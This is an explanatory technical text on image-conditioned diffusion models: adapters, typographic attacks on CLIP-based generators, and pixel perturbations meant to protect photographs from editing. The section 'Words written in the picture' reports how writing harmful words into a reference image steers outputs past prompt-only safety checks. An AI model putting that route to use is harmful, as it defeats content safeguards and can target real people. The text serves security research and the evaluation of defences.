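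An image adapter uses CLIP's image encoder instead. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, added one to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing the original network. A small network turns CLIP's single vector for the reference picture into four vectors, each as long as a text vector. Every cross-attention layer gets a second pair of matrices, which produce keys K′ and values V′ from these four vectors. The queries stay the same, and the layer adds the two results:

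output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V + λ · softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) V′

The user can set λ, the weight of the picture. At 0, the model works as it did without the adapter.

In the earlier attention example, the text contributed 0.674 for fur and 0.254 for sand. Suppose the user adds a picture of an empty beach, which contributes 0.1 for fur and 0.9 for sand at the same position. With λ at 1, the output is 0.774 for fur and 1.154 for sand, so the position moves mainly towards sand. With λ at 0.5, the two are almost equal, at 0.724 and 0.704. The picture's contribution can therefore outweigh the text's in the sum, even though each has its own softmax weights and the picture takes no attention away from the words.

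Ye and colleagues also tried adding the picture's vectors to the list of text vectors instead of giving them separate matrices. The results resembled the reference picture less, probably because the frozen matrices had been trained only for text. The adapter has about 22 million parameters, less than 3% of the number in the U-Net. It reproduces the content and style of a reference picture but not the exact identity of its subject.

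### Words written in the picture

CLIP's image encoder responds to writing in a picture as well as to objects, perhaps because web captions often repeat words visible in the picture. A portrait with the word "hat" written across it can therefore get a vector closer to that of a person wearing a hat. In *Not Just Text* (2024, presented at CVPR 2025), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues tested whether writing in a picture also misleads image generators.

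They wrote words on 1,000 celebrity portraits in different ways, which gave a dataset of 37,000 pictures. They tested UnCLIP, the design behind DALL-E 2, and IP-Adapter with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX. In the main test, the prompt asked only for the look of an old film photograph. The measure was the CLIP score between the output and the written word. This table shows how much the writing raised that score, averaged over the four systems:

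| Written word | Visible writing | Nearly invisible writing |
|---|---|---|
| A word for nudity | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| A word for bloodshed | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| Two words for ethnic or regional origin | 0.032 and 0.037 | 0.009 and 0.012 |
| "Hat" | 0.053 | 0.010 |

Without the writing, the scores were between 0.16 and 0.18. Nouns for objects raised the scores most, by an average of 0.053, compared with 0.018 for verbs and 0.012 for adjectives. The word's position hardly mattered.

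For the nearly invisible version, the researchers hid dark letters in a black border. The average increase for "hat" comes almost entirely from FLUX, where the score rose by 0.036. In the other three systems, it changed by less than 0.004 in either direction, which could be chance. So hidden writing is a plausible risk for some systems, but this evidence doesn't show a general risk.

If some of the lettering remains in the output, CLIP may respond to the letters again and give a higher score even though nobody in the picture is wearing a hat. The averages also don't show how many pictures changed in a way a person would notice.

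Cheng and colleagues tried five prompt checks, including a list of banned words, a language model and a detector that examines the text embedding. All five caught prompts that contained a harmful word, but none flagged the harmless prompt that accompanied the altered portraits. This is expected, since the harmful word was in the picture and the checks examined only the prompt. Telling the generator to ignore text made almost no difference to the scores.

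A filter that examines the finished picture flagged 16.6% of outputs for the nudity word and 4.0% for the bloodshed word. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs showed nudity or blood, because a low rate could mean that the filter missed harmful pictures or that few pictures were harmful.

The weakness seems to come from CLIP's image encoder. Emu2, a multimodal language model that also uses a CLIP image encoder, was sensitive to writing in the picture too. Stable Diffusion 3 was less sensitive when it took in the picture through its autoencoder, which learns to preserve the shapes of letters but is not trained to link them to the word's meaning. Lowering λ in an adapter should weaken the effect, but it would also weaken everything the user wanted from the reference picture.

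### Making a photograph hard to edit

A protective perturbation changes the pixels instead of adding words. UnGANable does this against GAN inversion, and Nightshade uses similar changes to corrupt a model's training. The methods below act on an already trained diffusion model when somebody tries to edit the photograph. Most of them change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255.

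PhotoGuard, from 2023, targets the image encoder. In simplified form, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(x_target)‖²

*x* is the photograph, E is the autoencoder's encoder, and *x_target* is an unrelated picture, such as a plain black one. The editor then starts from a compressed array that misrepresents the photograph. A second version of PhotoGuard runs the whole editing process and pushes the final picture towards the target, as *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) explains. Targeting the final picture is closer to what the owner wants, but it takes much more computation.

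AdvDM, also from 2023, targets the denoising process. It turns the training goal around and looks for the change that makes the network's noise estimate as wrong as possible:

maximise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

The average covers random noise and random steps. But an editor goes through the steps in order, and a network that makes an error at one step may correct it at the next. Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, therefore target the whole inversion path. One version of their method, DIA-PT, maximises the distance between the two ends of the path:

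‖z_T(x + δ) − E(x + δ)‖²

z_T is the noisy array that inversion produces from the protected photograph. The other version, DIA-R, runs the process forwards again and maximises the difference between the reconstruction and the photograph. To save memory, the software works backwards through the path one step at a time when it calculates how to change the pixels. DIA-PT takes about 40 seconds per picture and DIA-R almost two minutes.

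Hong and colleagues tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 700 pictures and nine combinations of inversion and editing. They let every method change a picture by up to 0.05, or nearly 13 colour levels. The table shows the CLIP score between the edited picture and the requested text for four of the combinations. A lower score means the protection disrupted the edit more.

| Editing method | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
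|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.257 | 0.246 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Null-text inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.256 | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
| Negative-prompt inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.255 | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.151 |
| Direct inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.263 |

DIA disrupted most combinations more than the two older methods did, although another method, PID, reached 0.212 with plain DDIM inversion. None of the protections in the table lowered the score when the edit used direct inversion, which corrects the editing path as it goes.

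The scores in the table measure only how well the result fits the text. Across all nine combinations, protection also led to larger changes in the parts of the picture that should have stayed the same. Their structural similarity to the original fell from 0.81 without protection to 0.66 with PhotoGuard, 0.59 with AdvDM and DIA-R, and 0.57 with DIA-PT.

### Reducing the influence of the text

Image-to-video models turn a photograph into a short clip, guided by a prompt. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Prompt*, noticed that several of these models produce much worse clips without a prompt. The motion suffers, and people and objects lose their shape. Their protection is meant to cause the same failure by reducing the model's attention to the text.

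CogVideoX uses joint attention, in which video tokens draw on text, image and other video tokens through one softmax. Anti-Prompt lowers the attention scores for the text and raises the rest. Suppose one text token and one image token each have a score of 2, and so a weight of 0.5. If the text's score falls to 1 and the image's rises to 3, the text's weight drops to 0.12. In LTX-Video, which uses cross-attention, Anti-Prompt reduces the contribution of the text layers and increases that of the layers without text. In both models, it also pushes the compressed photograph towards a black image, much as PhotoGuard does.

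The limit was 8/255, and the test used 355 pictures. A vision-language model rated the clips from 1 to 5 on four aspects, where a low score means obvious faults:

| Video model | Unprotected | I2VGuard, an older method | Anti-Prompt | Anti-Prompt, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 4.58 | 3.92 | 3.25 | 2.99 |
| LTX-Video | 4.13 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 2.38 |

The last column looks even better than the one before it, but the new prompts also lowered the scores of unprotected pictures, to 4.38 and 3.13. On CogVideoX, attacking the image encoder alone gave a score of 4.11, so the changes to attention account for much of the effect. People comparing three clips of the same scene chose the Anti-Prompt clip as the worst 79.1% of the time.

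A bad clip can still harm the person in it. On CogVideoX, the score for keeping the subject recognisable fell only from 4.86 to 4.37, so viewers could probably still often recognise the person.

### Protecting against an unknown instruction

The owner has to protect a photograph before anyone decides how to edit it, and a perturbation calculated for one instruction may work less well for another. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tries to reduce this problem by considering several ways an edit could continue.

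Their software runs the editor for the first part of the process and then adds different random noise to create four versions of the unfinished picture. Completing all four would take too long, so it estimates each final result in a single step. For an editor trained with rectified flow, the estimate is

ẑ₀ = z_t − t · v

Here *v* is the direction from picture to noise that the network predicts. The software then adjusts the photograph to maximise the average of

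1 − cos(ẑ₀, z_ref)

where z_ref is the result of the same edit on the unprotected photograph. The perturbation should therefore disrupt several possible outcomes instead of one.

Gu and colleagues tested SPIN with a limit of 8/255 on 500 pictures, each with its original instruction and five new ones. They used InstructPix2Pix and an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3. The protection counted as successful if the edit ignored the instruction or the picture was badly degraded, according to two vision-language models:

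| Method | SD3, original instruction | SD3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, original instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 58% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| PhotoGuard, full version | 66% | 64% | 83% | 81% |
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| SPIN | 90% | 85% | 94% | 91% |

SPIN did best in every column. It took 16 seconds per picture on a fast consumer graphics card, compared with 311 seconds for the full version of PhotoGuard.

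The comparison doesn't include unprotected pictures, and the results for the encoder version of PhotoGuard suggest that some edits would have failed without protection. This version doesn't use an instruction to protect a picture, yet on SD3 its success rate was nine points higher for the new instructions, which may have been harder to carry out.

Someone who wants to edit a photograph can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of getting past SPIN, ten attempts would have an 80% chance of producing at least one usable edit. Attempts on the same photograph are probably not independent, so the real figure could be much lower, but SPIN's success rate per edit still overstates how well it protects the photograph.

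These methods also do not distinguish between harmful and harmless edits. Shen, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TarPro* that such protections spoil ordinary edits while letting some malicious ones through. They train a network to produce perturbations meant to block only harmful requests. If an instruction combines a harmless request with a sexual or violent one, the editor should produce the same result as it would from the harmless request alone. Harmless instructions should work as usual. This would suit someone who wants others to be able to adapt a picture, but the perturbation has to work against harmful requests whose wording did not appear in training.

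### When protection improves the edit

Tang and colleagues tested whether protecting a photograph stops edits from following the prompt. They applied PhotoGuard to more than 8,000 photographs, then edited the protected and unprotected versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in image-to-image mode. Some prompts described a scene close to the original, and others described something completely different. According to CLIP, the edited protected version matched the prompt at least as well as the edited unprotected one in 54% of cases for close prompts and 62% for distant ones. A related measure gave 62% and 68%.

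The effect was stronger when the prompt asked for a famous art style, at 78% by CLIP and 68% by the other measure. For paintings protected with two other tools, Mist and Glaze, the figures were only 54% to 57%. Because the counts include ties, the lowest figures show little more than a failure of the protection to reduce the fit.

Ordinary random noise produced the same trend. Tang and colleagues explain that a diffusion model replaces noise with content guided by the prompt. A perturbation makes the compressed picture noisier, so the output can follow the text more closely. If so, a perturbation too weak to disrupt the edit could make the requested change easier.

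This doesn't necessarily contradict the better results for DIA and SPIN, because those methods are newer and Gu and colleagues also count a badly degraded picture as a success. Tang and colleagues' main measures compare the result only with the prompt, so a picture could score well because the model has replaced much of the original, which may be what the owner of a portrait hoped for. Tang and colleagues argue that the outputs still share content with the originals and look realistic, and so would satisfy someone who wanted to misuse the photograph.

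### Compression, resizing and other models

A photograph posted online rarely stays exactly as the owner saved it, since websites and phones often compress or resize it. Hong and colleagues tested this with DDIM inversion. The score for an unprotected photograph was 0.257, and these are the scores for protected ones:

| Protection | No change | Light JPEG compression | Stronger JPEG compression | Cropped and resized |
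|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.261 | 0.258 |
| AdvDM | 0.245 | 0.246 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| DIA-PT | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.248 |
| DIA-R | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.250 | 0.248 |

Even light compression removed PhotoGuard's effect on how well the edited picture matched the text. After stronger compression, the match score was higher than for an unprotected photograph, as Tang and colleagues' explanation would predict. DIA-PT kept only about a tenth of its effect and DIA-R about a third, while AdvDM's effect hardly changed. The protections still damaged the rest of the picture somewhat. After stronger compression, the structural similarity of the unedited areas was 0.72 with DIA-R, compared with 0.81 without protection. Techniques designed to remove perturbations can weaken protection further, a limitation Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

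DIA can also be less effective when the picture is edited with a different model. Hong and colleagues calculated DIA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then edited the pictures with versions 2.0 and 2.1. DIA-PT lowered the CLIP score by 0.022 on version 1.4, but by only 0.006 on 2.0 and 0.011 on 2.1. DIA-R lowered it more than DIA-PT on both newer versions, by 0.016 and 0.021 respectively.

Anti-Prompt transferred well from CogVideoX to LTX-Video, but not the other way. Perturbations calculated on CogVideoX lowered LTX-Video's score to 3.25, almost as far as those made for LTX-Video. Perturbations calculated on LTX-Video lowered CogVideoX's score only to 4.15, compared with 3.25 for those made for CogVideoX.

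To protect a photograph from a closed editor such as Nano Banana Pro, its owner has to make a perturbation on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. Newer open models may differ more from each other than the Stable Diffusion versions that Hong and colleagues tested. Stable Diffusion 3, for instance, has a different autoencoder from earlier versions, so a perturbation that works against the old encoder may have little effect on the new one.

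The person who wants to edit the photograph can also wait for new tools. The owner has to choose a perturbation before publishing and can't update the copies that other people have saved. Hong and colleagues expect that DIA could lose its effect if new inversion methods or new kinds of image model replace the current ones. A photograph that resists every editing tool available today could still be easy to edit in a few years, and the person needs only one tool that gets past the protection.
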